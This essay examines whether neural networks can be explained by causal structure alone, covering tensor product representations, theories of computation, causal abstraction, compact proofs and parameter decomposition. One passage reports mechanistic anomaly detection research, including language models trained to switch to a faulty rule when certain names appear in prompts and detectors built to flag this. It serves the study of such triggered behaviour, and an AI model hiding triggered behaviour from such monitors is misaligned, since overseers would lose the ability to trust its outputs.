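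The simplest choice for a network's syntax is still each activation's value and place in the network. This is exact, because these are the quantities in the network's equations. But syntax also sorts things into types. Two handwritten Ps count as the same letter despite small differences in the ink, and a digital circuit might treat anything from 0 to 5 volts as "0" and anything from 5 to 10 volts as "1". In many networks, by contrast, activations of 0.95 and 0.951 have slightly different effects, and nothing marks them as two copies of one symbol. Egan points out in *How to Think about Mental Content* that even describing a physical state as a symbol or a node in a network involves "significant abstraction and idealization".

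Some units behave almost like switches. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, gives the example of the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which some networks use where others use ReLU. Raising x from 0 to 1 increases the output from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising x from 6 to 7 increases it only from 0.998 to 0.999. Boleda also describes an experiment in which Bau and colleagues changed the value of one unit in a translation system, which turned a French verb from the past tense, "a appuyé", into the present, "appuie". She concludes that language models combine nearly discrete processing, especially of grammar, with continuous processing. If so, activations may resemble symbols in some parts of a network and not in others.

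Weights are more like a program's rules than the symbols it manipulates, because they are fixed while a network is in use and so can't record which input the network has received.

Directions in activation space are more promising, because many different activation patterns can share a direction. But adding directions together loses their order, so directions that a network merely adds would provide a vocabulary but no grammar. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loss of order with made-up vectors for two words. If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), their sum is (2.6, 1.5) whichever word comes first. By the same reasoning, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector.

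### Approximate symbols

McCoy and colleagues propose that trained networks solve this problem by combining each item with its position. Their model is the *tensor product representation*, which co-author Paul Smolensky introduced in the 1980s. It describes a structure as a set of *fillers*, such as words, each paired with a *role*, such as subject or object. Fillers and roles are both vectors. To combine a filler with a role, we multiply every number in one by every number in the other, which gives a table. We then add up the tables for all the pairs.

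For example, let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" (3, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become:

| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

Each noun fills one column, with the subject on the left, so the order is preserved. The full formula is W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where fᵢ and rᵢ are the fillers and roles and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result to fit the network's activation space. Someone who looked at single activations might therefore see no pattern, even if the whole vector had this structure.

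To test the idea, the researchers choose a set of roles and fit the formula's vectors as closely as possible to the network's own. They then replace the original vectors with the formula's and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answers. Their most extensive test was on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, with six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. They replaced the vectors for the variable part of the input in all 25 layers. With the best set of roles, accuracy on every task stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

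The researchers also edited separate parts of the structure to test whether the model uses them, which a close fit alone wouldn't show. Given −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the formula's vectors for 3 in its position and added those for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Across 31 types of edit, including moving adjectives from the object of a sentence to its subject, the average success rate was 90.3%.

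How well the formula fits depends on the roles it uses. In small networks that manipulated lists of letters, a scheme with 21 roles did better than one with 729, and a scheme that ignored order failed whenever the task depended on order. But McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a formula that fits well may contain more structure than the network does, and that it describes the network's vectors without explaining how the network produces them.

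McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are almost, but not quite, symbol systems. In one experiment, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's vector for the full stop at its end. The decoder reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the formula's vectors, even though it had never seen those in training. They take this to mean that the formula is a cleaner version of a structure that the model only approximates. That is plausible, but they computed the formula's vectors from the actual words of each sentence, so some of the improvement may come from restoring information that the model's vector had lost.

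The fillers in this work are words and numerals, not the things they stand for, and the formula would be the same if "cats" meant dogs. The formula is therefore much closer to syntax in the older sense than a list of activations is, but it is less exact. About one edit in ten failed. Better roles might reduce that number, but only the activations and weights are certain to always give the right result. The best roles for GPT-OSS were also specific to each task, such as a letter's place in the list assigned to a particular variable, and the researchers had to use their own understanding of code and grammar to find them. They therefore found the syntax by first interpreting the inputs, though this does not make content a cause of the model's outputs.

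Symbols were also supposed to explain why some abilities occur together. In 1988, Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", because both thoughts have the same parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that a system could have both abilities for another reason, such as storing each sentence whole. McCoy and colleagues have some evidence against mere storage, because in most of their tests the formula still worked for pairs of words and positions that they had left out when fitting it. But they accept that networks often fail when a familiar word appears in a position it never occupied in training. Networks learn the syntax that McCoy and colleagues found, and it may not extend far beyond the training data. The argument from identical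 networks does not depend on syntax, and it applies equally to an untrained network with random weights.

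## The case that causal structure is enough

Someone who doubts that networks contain symbols can still try to explain them without content, by appealing to their causal structure. Philosophers developed this approach to answer the broader question of what makes it true that a physical object, such as a laptop or a brain, performs one computation and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* attributes to Fodor the slogan "no computation without representation", which means that an object computes only if it processes representations. David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini both reject the slogan. Chalmers holds that causal organisation is enough for computation, whereas Piccinini thinks a computing system must also have a function.

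### Chalmers's automata

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, proposes that a physical system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. He defines this precisely using an abstract machine called a *combinatorial-state automaton* (CSA). A CSA has a list of components, each with a value. For each combination of current values and inputs, its rules determine the next value of every component and the output.

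For example, we can write the logic circuit for the four-input task as a CSA with inputs A₁ to A₄, internal components B₁ and B₂, and output C. Each of the three gates still checks whether its two inputs are equal, but C now compares the values that B₁ and B₂ had one step earlier. The inputs A₁ to A₄ have 16 combinations of values, and B₁ and B₂ have 4, so a full table of rules has 64 rows.

A physical system implements this CSA if it has separate parts for B₁ and B₂, if we can sort the states of each part into 0s and 1s, and if the system reliably follows all 64 rows. For example, if B₁ is 0, B₂ is 1 and the input is (1, 1, 0, 0), both components must become 1 and the output must be 0. This must be what *would* happen even if the case never comes up. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, uses this requirement against Putnam's argument that even a rock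 implements every automaton of a simpler kind. The requirement of separate parts also rules out some devices that give the right outputs. A device that looked up each answer in a list of sixteen wouldn't implement this CSA if no part of it held the result of comparing the first pair.

The definition does not refer to what B₁ represents. Chalmers thinks this is right, because computations are "specified syntactically, not semantically". Turing defined his machines by their mechanism alone. A Turing machine with randomly chosen instructions will probably have no sensible interpretation, but a device can still implement it. Engineers also check that a computer runs a program by examining its causal organisation, without considering content. Chalmers adds that semantic content is so poorly understood that it needs a foundation itself, and that computation could hardly help to provide one if its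 definition relied on content.

The random machine argument is the best of these. It shows that a system can compute without representing anything, but leaves open whether content helps to identify the computations of systems that do represent things. Chalmers accepts that some systems have content, and thinks they have it because of their causal organisation and relations. He suggests that in a neural network, patterns over many units have content, while the single units that the rules govern may have none. If so, we can state all the rules without mentioning anything that has content.

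Chalmers's argument about explanation relies on what he calls *causal topology*, the pattern of interaction among a system's parts regardless of their material. If we replaced each part of a stomach with a piece of metal that kept the same pattern, the stomach would no longer digest food. But if we replaced each neuron in a brain with a chip that responded to inputs in the same way, Chalmers argues, the brain would keep its mental properties, except those that depend partly on the environment, such as knowledge. He concludes that computation provides a general framework for explaining behaviour, because behaviour depends on causal organisation, and details about neurons matter only to the extent that they affect it.

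Chalmers says that his thesis is "not an exclusive thesis", and that some explanations will also refer to neurons or to the environment. The claim that causal structure explains a network completely is therefore stronger than his. He also doesn't claim that content matters only in so far as it affects causal organisation.

CSAs have discrete values, while the activations in a network's equations can vary continuously. Chalmers replies that a discrete model can approximate a continuous process as closely as we like. The problem is smaller for artificial networks, since a digital computer can store only finitely many values for each activation.

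### Piccinini's functions

On Chalmers's account, every physical system implements some computation, and even a rock implements an automaton with a single state. Chalmers sees no harm in this, because very few systems implement any given complex automaton. Piccinini (2015), in *Does Computation Require Representation?*, sees it as a defect, since a rock doesn't seem to compute in the sense that a laptop does.

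Piccinini explains the difference without using representation, because a computer can alphabetise strings of letters that mean nothing. He defines a computing system as a mechanism, a system of organised components that perform functions, which must itself have the function of manipulating vehicles according to a rule that is sensitive to differences between portions of them. A vehicle here is a physical variable that a system can take in, change and pass on, whether or not it carries content. The alphabetising computer qualifies because its rule treats "ab" and "ba" differently. A rock has no function, so it doesn't qualify.

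The vehicles must also be medium-independent, meaning roughly that the same computation could run in mechanical or electronic parts. This excludes the stomach, whose function depends on the chemistry of food. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley agrees that an account of computation without representation would be useful, but argues that Piccinini's account fails because it requires medium independence.

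On Chalmers's account, all neural networks compute. Piccinini disagrees, arguing in *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't* that many do but some, possibly including brains, do not.

Chalmers and Piccinini also treat mistakes differently. The misprinted version of the four-input network, with +0.99 instead of −0.99, gives "match" only when both pairs are the same, so it behaves like a circuit whose last gate is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. On Chalmers's account, the misprinted network implements the AND circuit perfectly, but on Piccinini's, if its function is to judge whether two relations match, it gets the wrong answer whenever both pairs differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this ability to explain miscomputation as a possible advantage of Piccinini's account.

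But we can't determine a network's function from its weights. Piccinini explains functions as causal contributions to the goals of organisms, which for an artefact presumably include the goals of its users. He holds that these are ordinary causal facts, and that nobody has to interpret a system for it to compute. His account doesn't require representation, but it relies on facts beyond the network's own causal structure.

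Describing a system's function may also bring semantic content back in. We can describe an adding machine by the numerals it takes in or by the numbers those numerals stand for. In *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, Piccinini holds that a description of a neural system's task should mention what its inputs and outputs stand for. He calls this a semantic functional description and says it would be the same whether or not the system did its job by computing.

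Chalmers avoids this complication, but his standard for computing something is very easy to meet. In a reply in *Discussion on the Relationship between Computation, Information, Cognition, and Their Embodiment*, a supporter of the mechanistic account grants that we can redescribe any causal process as a computation, but sees little insight in doing so unless it helps us predict, explain or control something. This is a good reason not to describe rocks as computing, but it doesn't count against describing a trained network by its causal structure, because researchers usually want to predict and control the network.

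### Causal abstraction

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) says that the strictest definition of mechanistic interpretability requires a complete causal pathway from a model's inputs to its outputs. For example, some components of language models help to continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and copying the letter after it. To meet the definition, researchers would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns the copied letter into a prediction. A pathway that listed every number in the computation would be far too long to follow, so researchers need to simplify it without getting the causes wrong.

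Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to do this, and present it as a more precise version of Chalmers's idea that causal structure mirrors formal structure. A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a set of possible values and a function that computes its value from those of other variables. The four-input network is a causal model with thirteen variables, and the logic circuit is one with seven. To run a model, we start with the inputs and compute the other variables in order. The simplest kind of intervention replaces a variable's function with a fixed value.

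Call the network L, for low-level, and the circuit H, for high-level. Two maps connect them. The *alignment map*, τ, turns the values of the network's variables into values for the circuit's variables. The other map, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the circuit. Together they form an *exact transformation* if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H with ω(i))

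On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and then run the circuit. If the two sides always match, the circuit correctly predicts the effect of every intervention that the maps cover.

In a *constructive abstraction*, the maps come from grouping the network's variables. Each of the circuit's variables has its own group, which doesn't overlap with the others, and a rule for computing its value from that group. B₁, for example, has the group h₁ and h₂, and is 1 when they are equal. Some of the network's variables may belong to no group, like the units in its second hidden layer. We can predict the effect of setting those units from the full arithmetic, but not from the circuit.

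### One interchange in the four-input network

An *interchange intervention* sets some of a network's variables to the values they would have on a different input. To test whether h₁ and h₂ play the role of B₁, we can copy their values from a run on (1, 0, 0, 0) into a run on (1, 1, 0, 0):

1. On (1, 0, 0, 0), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0.
2. On (1, 1, 0, 0), both would normally be 0, the final sum would be 0 and the reading would be "match". We set them to 1 and 0 instead.
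3. The difference for the first pair, a, is now 1, while b is still 0. The final sum becomes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the reading flips to "no match".
4. In the circuit, B₁ is 0 on (1, 0, 0, 0). We copy this value into the circuit's run on (1, 1, 0, 0), where B₂ is 1. Since 0 and 1 are unequal, C is 0, which also means "no match".

Both sides of the formula therefore give the same result, with B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 and C = 0. But this is a weak test, because the input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives "no match" on its own, and the interchange might just have copied that output.

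A better test copies the same two values into a run on (1, 1, 1, 0). Without the interchange, both inputs give a final sum of 0.01 and a reading of "no match". With it, a and b are both 1, the sum is −1.98 and the reading is "match". The circuit also predicts this, because B₁ and B₂ are now both 0.

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. The four-input network passes all 256 tests of B₁, one for each way to choose the two inputs from the sixteen, so its IIA is 100%. If we instead assign h₁ alone to B₁, the IIA drops to about 69%, because h₁ is 0 when the first pair is (0, 1) even though its members differ. Copying nothing would still give an IIA of 50%, so a score means little unless we compare it with that of a poor alignment map.

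### A trained network and a rotation

Geiger and colleagues wrote the four-input network's weights by hand, and trained networks are rarely so tidy. Some researchers had argued that neural networks could not generalise properly on this task, known as hierarchical equality. Geiger and colleagues report that later experiments showed networks can generalise properly after standard training, as long as each object's code is spread over many input units. But those experiments did not show that the networks had learned the logic circuit's algorithm, which psychologists had proposed.

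When researchers tested this, they found the algorithm only after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer; assigning groups of units to the algorithm's variables had failed.

A rotation is one kind of *translation*, a change of variables that we can always reverse, so it loses no information. Suppose a layer has two units, p and q, and must store two results. Let d₁ be 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it does not, and let d₂ do the same for the second pair. The network might store them as

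p = (d₁ − d₂)/√2  
q = (d₁ + d₂)/√2

which amounts to a rotation of 45 degrees. The table shows two ways of copying a value from one run into another.

| Run | d₁ | d₂ | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Run to copy from | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Original run with p copied | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Original run with d₁ copied | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Copying p changes both results, so neither unit corresponds to d₁. To change d₁ alone, we have to compute d₁ and d₂ in both runs, copy d₁, and convert the new pair back into values for p and q. These values, 0 and 1.41, occurred in neither run.

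Allowing rotations seems reasonable because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of p and q, and d₁ is one such sum, (p + q)/√2, so the network can use it as easily as a single unit. The hierarchical-equality result is therefore good evidence that a trained network can have the causal structure of a simple algorithm even when none of its units matches a step of that algorithm. But the result covers one task, for which psychologists had already supplied a plausible algorithm.

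Geiger and colleagues say that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the system. Some translations are more questionable than a rotation. They describe another circuit, which compares the first pair and separately computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No variable in this circuit holds the result of comparing the second pair, but a translation can define one, because the two items in the second pair match exactly when the circuit's other two results are equal. To intervene on the translated circuit, we may have to give a variable in the original circuit a new function, because fixing its value isn't always enough.

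### If every what-if question has an answer

The argument that causal structure explains a network completely combines these tools with Woodward's account of explanation:

1. To explain what a system does is to identify what makes a difference to it, and so to answer questions about what would happen if things were different.
2. A network's equations answer every such question about its units. An algorithm that is an exact transformation of the network answers many of them in a form that people can follow.
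3. Neither the equations nor the algorithm mentions content.
4. So there is nothing left for content to explain.

Geiger and colleagues accept much of this. They write that implementation under translation "looks impeccable" by a purely interventionist standard, because it guarantees control of the network for every question that can be posed in the algorithm's terms. But they hold that some true claims of implementation don't explain much.

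The argument's weak point is that it generalizes from questions about the network's units to all questions. We might also ask what the network would have done if the faces had been different. We can't answer that from the network's equations alone, because they start with the inputs and don't include the faces. A defender of causal structure can reply by adding a variable to the causal model for whether the faces match, and recording how the faces affect the inputs. The enlarged model then shows that a match makes h₃ and h₄ equal, which affects the output, without using the notion of content. Someone who thinks content is needed must then show what we would gain by adding that h₃ and h₄ *represent* the match.

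This reply is strong, but it takes the algorithm and the inputs as given. Neither choice follows from the network's equations.

Which algorithm a network implements depends on which translations we permit. With no limit, and under mild conditions, every network implements every algorithm. Some philosophers would set the limit by content, permitting only interventions on states that represent something. A defender of causal structure needs another rule, such as permitting only rotations and similar linear changes, or preferring simple algorithms that predict behaviour on new inputs. Such rules needn't mention content, but they do add something to causal structure, because a complicated translation can satisfy the formula for an exact transformation as well as a simple one can.

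The choice of inputs matters even for the four-input network. It passes every interchange test on 0s and 1s, but it sometimes fails if we allow all numbers between 0 and 1. When the two differences are 0.8 and 0.002, its final sum is

0.798 − (0.99 × 0.802) ≈ 0.004

so the reading is "no match", although both pairs differ and the circuit gives "match". This happens whenever one difference is less than 1/199 of the other and neither is zero.

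Whether this is a mistake depends on what the numbers stand for. If a gap of 0.002 reflects a real difference between two shapes, the network has given the wrong answer. If the gap is noise in two readings of the same shape, "no match" is correct, and the circuit is wrong to treat the pair as different. The defender can handle either case by stating in numbers which gaps count as differences, and causal facts will then determine how well the network follows the revised algorithm. But the reason for choosing one threshold over another comes from the shapes the numbers stand for.

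## Methods that explain networks without saying what their parts represent

The argument that causal structure is enough would be more convincing if researchers could explain real networks without using meanings, but most don't try to. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure as breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Feature labels belong to the second step. Because labels can be unreliable, some researchers have looked for methods that need few or none.

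### Proofs of accuracy

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove something about it more quickly than someone who doesn't. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure of understanding. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

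Anyone can establish that figure by running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. This requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and a large language model has far too many possible inputs to be tested this way.

A shorter proof has to use facts about the mechanism. These transformers have a single attention layer, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. Gross and colleagues found that the layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and then copies whatever it gives weight to. The model therefore usually outputs the largest number, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

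One proof uses the layer's structure to check far fewer inputs. For example, the network must be right on the input (5, 17, 40, 23) if it is right on every input that ends in 23, has 40 as its largest number and contains at most one other value, either 5 or 17, such as (5, 5, 40, 23) and (17, 17, 40, 23). The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens rather than the fourth power. Even shorter "sub-cubic" proofs use the details of how the weight rises with the size of a number.

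No explanation covers every part of a network. For the parts that theirs leaves out, Gross and colleagues assume whatever values would do the most damage. A poor explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee, only a weak one. They tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
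| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The proofs in the last two rows need about the same amount of computing, but the better one doubles the guarantee by using the fact that some quantities in the network barely change with one of the inputs. Gross and colleagues also found that the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the proposed mechanism more closely, though the relationship was loose.

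Proofs can also help to choose between rival explanations. Two groups had studied networks that combine permutations, and had come to different conclusions about how they work. In the main version of the task, the network receives two ways of reordering five objects and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as both in succession. There are 120 reorderings, which makes 14,400 possible inputs. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. They then wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and computes a guarantee in three steps:

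1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, it finds a minimum for the right answer's lead over its closest rival in the idealised network.
3. It finds a maximum for the difference between the real network's outputs and the idealised ones.

If the lead is too large for the difference to overturn, the real network must also be right. With the new explanation, the program ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The guarantee was lower for the other 55% of networks, so the new explanation may be incomplete for those.

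*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability work, recommends compact proofs for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation, whatever method produced it. It adds that a useful guarantee generally requires a causal explanation.

None of these proofs depends on what the numbers or permutations stand for, so the four numbers could be prices or ages. Meaning matters only in choosing what to prove. The method of Gross and colleagues works for any property with a formal specification, which is easy to write for "output the largest number." Specifying "tell the user the truth" is much harder, because the specification would have to determine which sentences are true, and that depends on what they mean.

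One way around this is to prove that a language model predicts a given body of text well, since the text supplies the right answers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how such a proof could work in principle. A *crosscoder* is a list of features that together reconstruct a network's activations at many layers. Researchers had to write the earlier proofs by hand for each task, but this method would apply to any network that has a crosscoder. So far, it gives useful guarantees only for single layers of one type, not for a whole network. The proof treats each feature as if it acted alone, and the error from ignoring interactions between features is too large.

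The paper's main practical result is a way to reduce those interactions. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each unit of one layer. With an ordinary crosscoder, this preserved 10% of what the full set of features achieved, compared with 63% for a crosscoder trained to avoid interactions. The measure of interaction doesn't use meaning, but the researchers relied on meaning to check it. They grouped features that interact strongly and reported that the groups made sense semantically.

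### Unusual mechanisms

As errors accumulate, a worst-case bound can far exceed the actual error. Suppose a hundred small errors, each of size 0.01, add up in a network's output. A proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives a total of 1. If their directions are unrelated, the total will typically be about 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they approximated several matrices separately. The error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

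They suggest settling for typical cases, and cite an approach from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that funded their work. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), ARC's founder Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu look for rules for *heuristic arguments*. Such an argument gives an estimate that treats quantities as unrelated, and the estimate is revised when someone points out a connection. Unlike a proof, it can be wrong, but it doesn't require assuming that every error points the same way.

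A heuristic argument about a large network might be far too long for anyone to read. ARC accepts this and wants explanations that a computer can find and use, whether or not people can follow them. This approach departs further from feature labels than compact proofs do, because compact proofs have so far started from an explanation that a person understood.

In 2022, Christiano proposed using such explanations for *mechanistic anomaly detection*. We first explain a network's behaviour on inputs where we trust it. When the network produces a new output, we check whether the same explanation accounts for it, and flag the output if it doesn't.

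The four-input network shows how this could work. Suppose we have tested it only on inputs where both pairs are the same. Every hidden unit and the output were 0 each time. On (1, 0, 1, 0), where both pairs differ, the output is 0 again, but four of the eight hidden units are 1. We could flag this run without knowing that the inputs stand for shapes and faces. However, "match" is the correct answer here. The flag would show that the network had reached its answer in an unfamiliar way, but we would still need to know the task to decide whether anything had gone wrong.

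In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simple detectors on the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of sixteen "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names.

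The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a random Bob-like case as stranger than a random Alice-like one, so guessing gives 0.5. One detector, which also had access to unlabelled test questions, averaged 0.94 on Mistral but only 0.79 on Llama. On Llama, average scores for tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked for every model and task.

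The same detector scored 0.93 and 0.81 on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer. These cases matter most for ARC's proposal because the output alone can't show which one the network used. However, Bob-like prompts also contain a different kind of name, so a detector may be reacting partly to the name. When Johnston and colleagues used more names to make it harder to rely on this difference, detection got worse or stayed the same on all but one task.

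These results are only indirect evidence about ARC's idea, because none of the detectors uses a formal explanation of the trusted behaviour, which is what ARC intends to use. Most of them measure how far a model's activations, or other internal quantities, are from their usual values.

### Splitting a network's weights into mechanisms

A proof can grade an explanation, but somebody has to think of the explanation first. *Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to find a network's mechanisms automatically, by splitting its weights into components. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, ask three things of the components:

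- *Faithfulness:* they add up to the network's weights.
- *Minimality:* as few as possible are needed for any one input.
- *Simplicity:* each involves as little computation as possible.

Their method trains a set of components P₁, P₂ and so on, to make three quantities small. With θ for the network's weights, these are:

faithfulness loss = mean squared difference between θ and ΣPᵢ  
minimality loss = difference between the network's output on x and the output with only the k most important components for x  
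simplicity loss = Σ|λ|ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1

The last sum is over the singular values λ of the matrices in the components in use. It is roughly the number of separate directions those components act along.

Braun and colleagues tried this on a toy network that compresses its inputs into a smaller number of hidden units and then reconstructs them. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Storing more features than there are units is called *superposition*, and it is one reason single units are hard to interpret. In a version with three inputs, two hidden units and b = 0, the columns of W could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). For the input (0, 1, 0), the hidden units are then −0.5 and 0.87, the sums before ReLU are about −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and the output is (0, 1, 0), which matches the input.

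There are several ways to split W into components that add up to W:

| Split | Components | Needed for (0, 1, 0) | Directions per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| By hidden unit (rows) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| By input (columns) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Splitting W by input does well on both simplicity and minimality, while leaving it whole fails on simplicity and splitting it by hidden unit fails on minimality. If we keep only the second column and set the others to zero, the output for (0, 1, 0) is still (0, 1, 0). Braun and colleagues' method found a split of this kind in their own toy network, with one component for each input feature, without anyone having to say what the inputs stood for.

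The method required too much computation for real language models, because every component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these components with much smaller pieces, each of which reads one direction in a layer's input and writes one direction in its output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 active pieces, and the model uses an average of 205 of them at each position in a text.

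The stricter version, from Bushnaq and colleagues, counts pieces as unneeded only if removing any combination of them, in whole or in part, preserves the output. The requirement covers every combination because two pieces might cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing one does. To check it, they search for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

In one example, the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547 after the text "< u , v". Using the simple test, which removes all the unneeded pieces at once, the researchers found a circuit of 14 pieces that predicts the bracket. The circuit failed completely when they restored the other pieces in damaging combinations. For a larger circuit, the simple test wrongly suggested that the first attention layer to carry bracket information made no difference to the prediction. When the researchers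 removed the relevant pieces from the model itself, the probability fell to 0.015.

The decomposition is far from complete. With only the pieces it marks as needed, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The results also hold only against fairly short searches for damaging combinations. After 20 search steps, the predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure, but after 160 steps they differed by 25.

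The training objective doesn't use feature labels, but Bushnaq and colleagues used them to interpret the pieces it produced. They examined the texts on which each piece matters, and described one piece as responding to the word "it" and others to opening angle brackets. They also used a language model as a judge, giving it several texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asking it to pick out the exception.

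In one experiment, the researchers picked a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed what it writes, so that the model would turn almost any emoticon into a surprised face, ":o". Conventional retraining on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. To choose the piece to edit, the researchers needed a description of when it was active. A purely causal explanation can include such descriptions, at least for emoticons and brackets, because they only state which strings trigger a piece.

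Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, object that a weight matrix can be split in many ways and that the weights alone don't show which split the network uses. Their method ties each component to a feature of the network's activations. They compared the two methods on one weight matrix in each of three models, using the intruder test, where guessing gives 0.20:

| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
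|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

The intruder test gives higher scores to components whose triggering texts share a theme that a judge can recognise, but a real mechanism might have no such theme. Cao and colleagues also removed components from Qwen to change chosen features. The effect was 6.7 times as well targeted as that of removing random components. For the older method, the figure was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

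They call their use of activations "semantic grounding", but it doesn't involve content in the philosophers' sense. The method learns its features by reconstructing activations from a few features at a time, and nobody labels the features first. The activations supplement the weights with information about the network's internal activity on real text.

### Formal comparisons of mechanisms

If two networks work the same way, an explanation of one should also explain the other. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share a mechanism without stating what either mechanism is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They check whether a network's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other network. If the networks share a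 mechanism, the two results should be equally common.

Each round includes one such comparison for each network. If the network's own variant is at least as close in s comparisons over n rounds, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds, for example, give 20 comparisons. If the network's own variant is closer in 10 of them, the score is 1, which suggests a shared mechanism. If it is closer in 18, the score is 0.2.

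Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. For each algorithm, they made 100 networks that implement it in different ways. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

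They then compared language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier research had found that two GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and the Pythia family uses another. The scores were consistent with that finding, averaging 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This is encouraging, but the evidence is not fully independent, because Sun and Toneva used the same earlier circuits to decide which parts they could safely alter.

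Content enters this method only through the choice of task, which determines the inputs. One copy of the four-input network could compare faces and another could compare arrows, and the test would find the same mechanism in both. Anyone who thinks that what a network represents is part of how it works has reason to doubt that the test captures everything. But a researcher who wants to transfer an explanation from a small model to a large one may see this insensitivity to content as an advantage.

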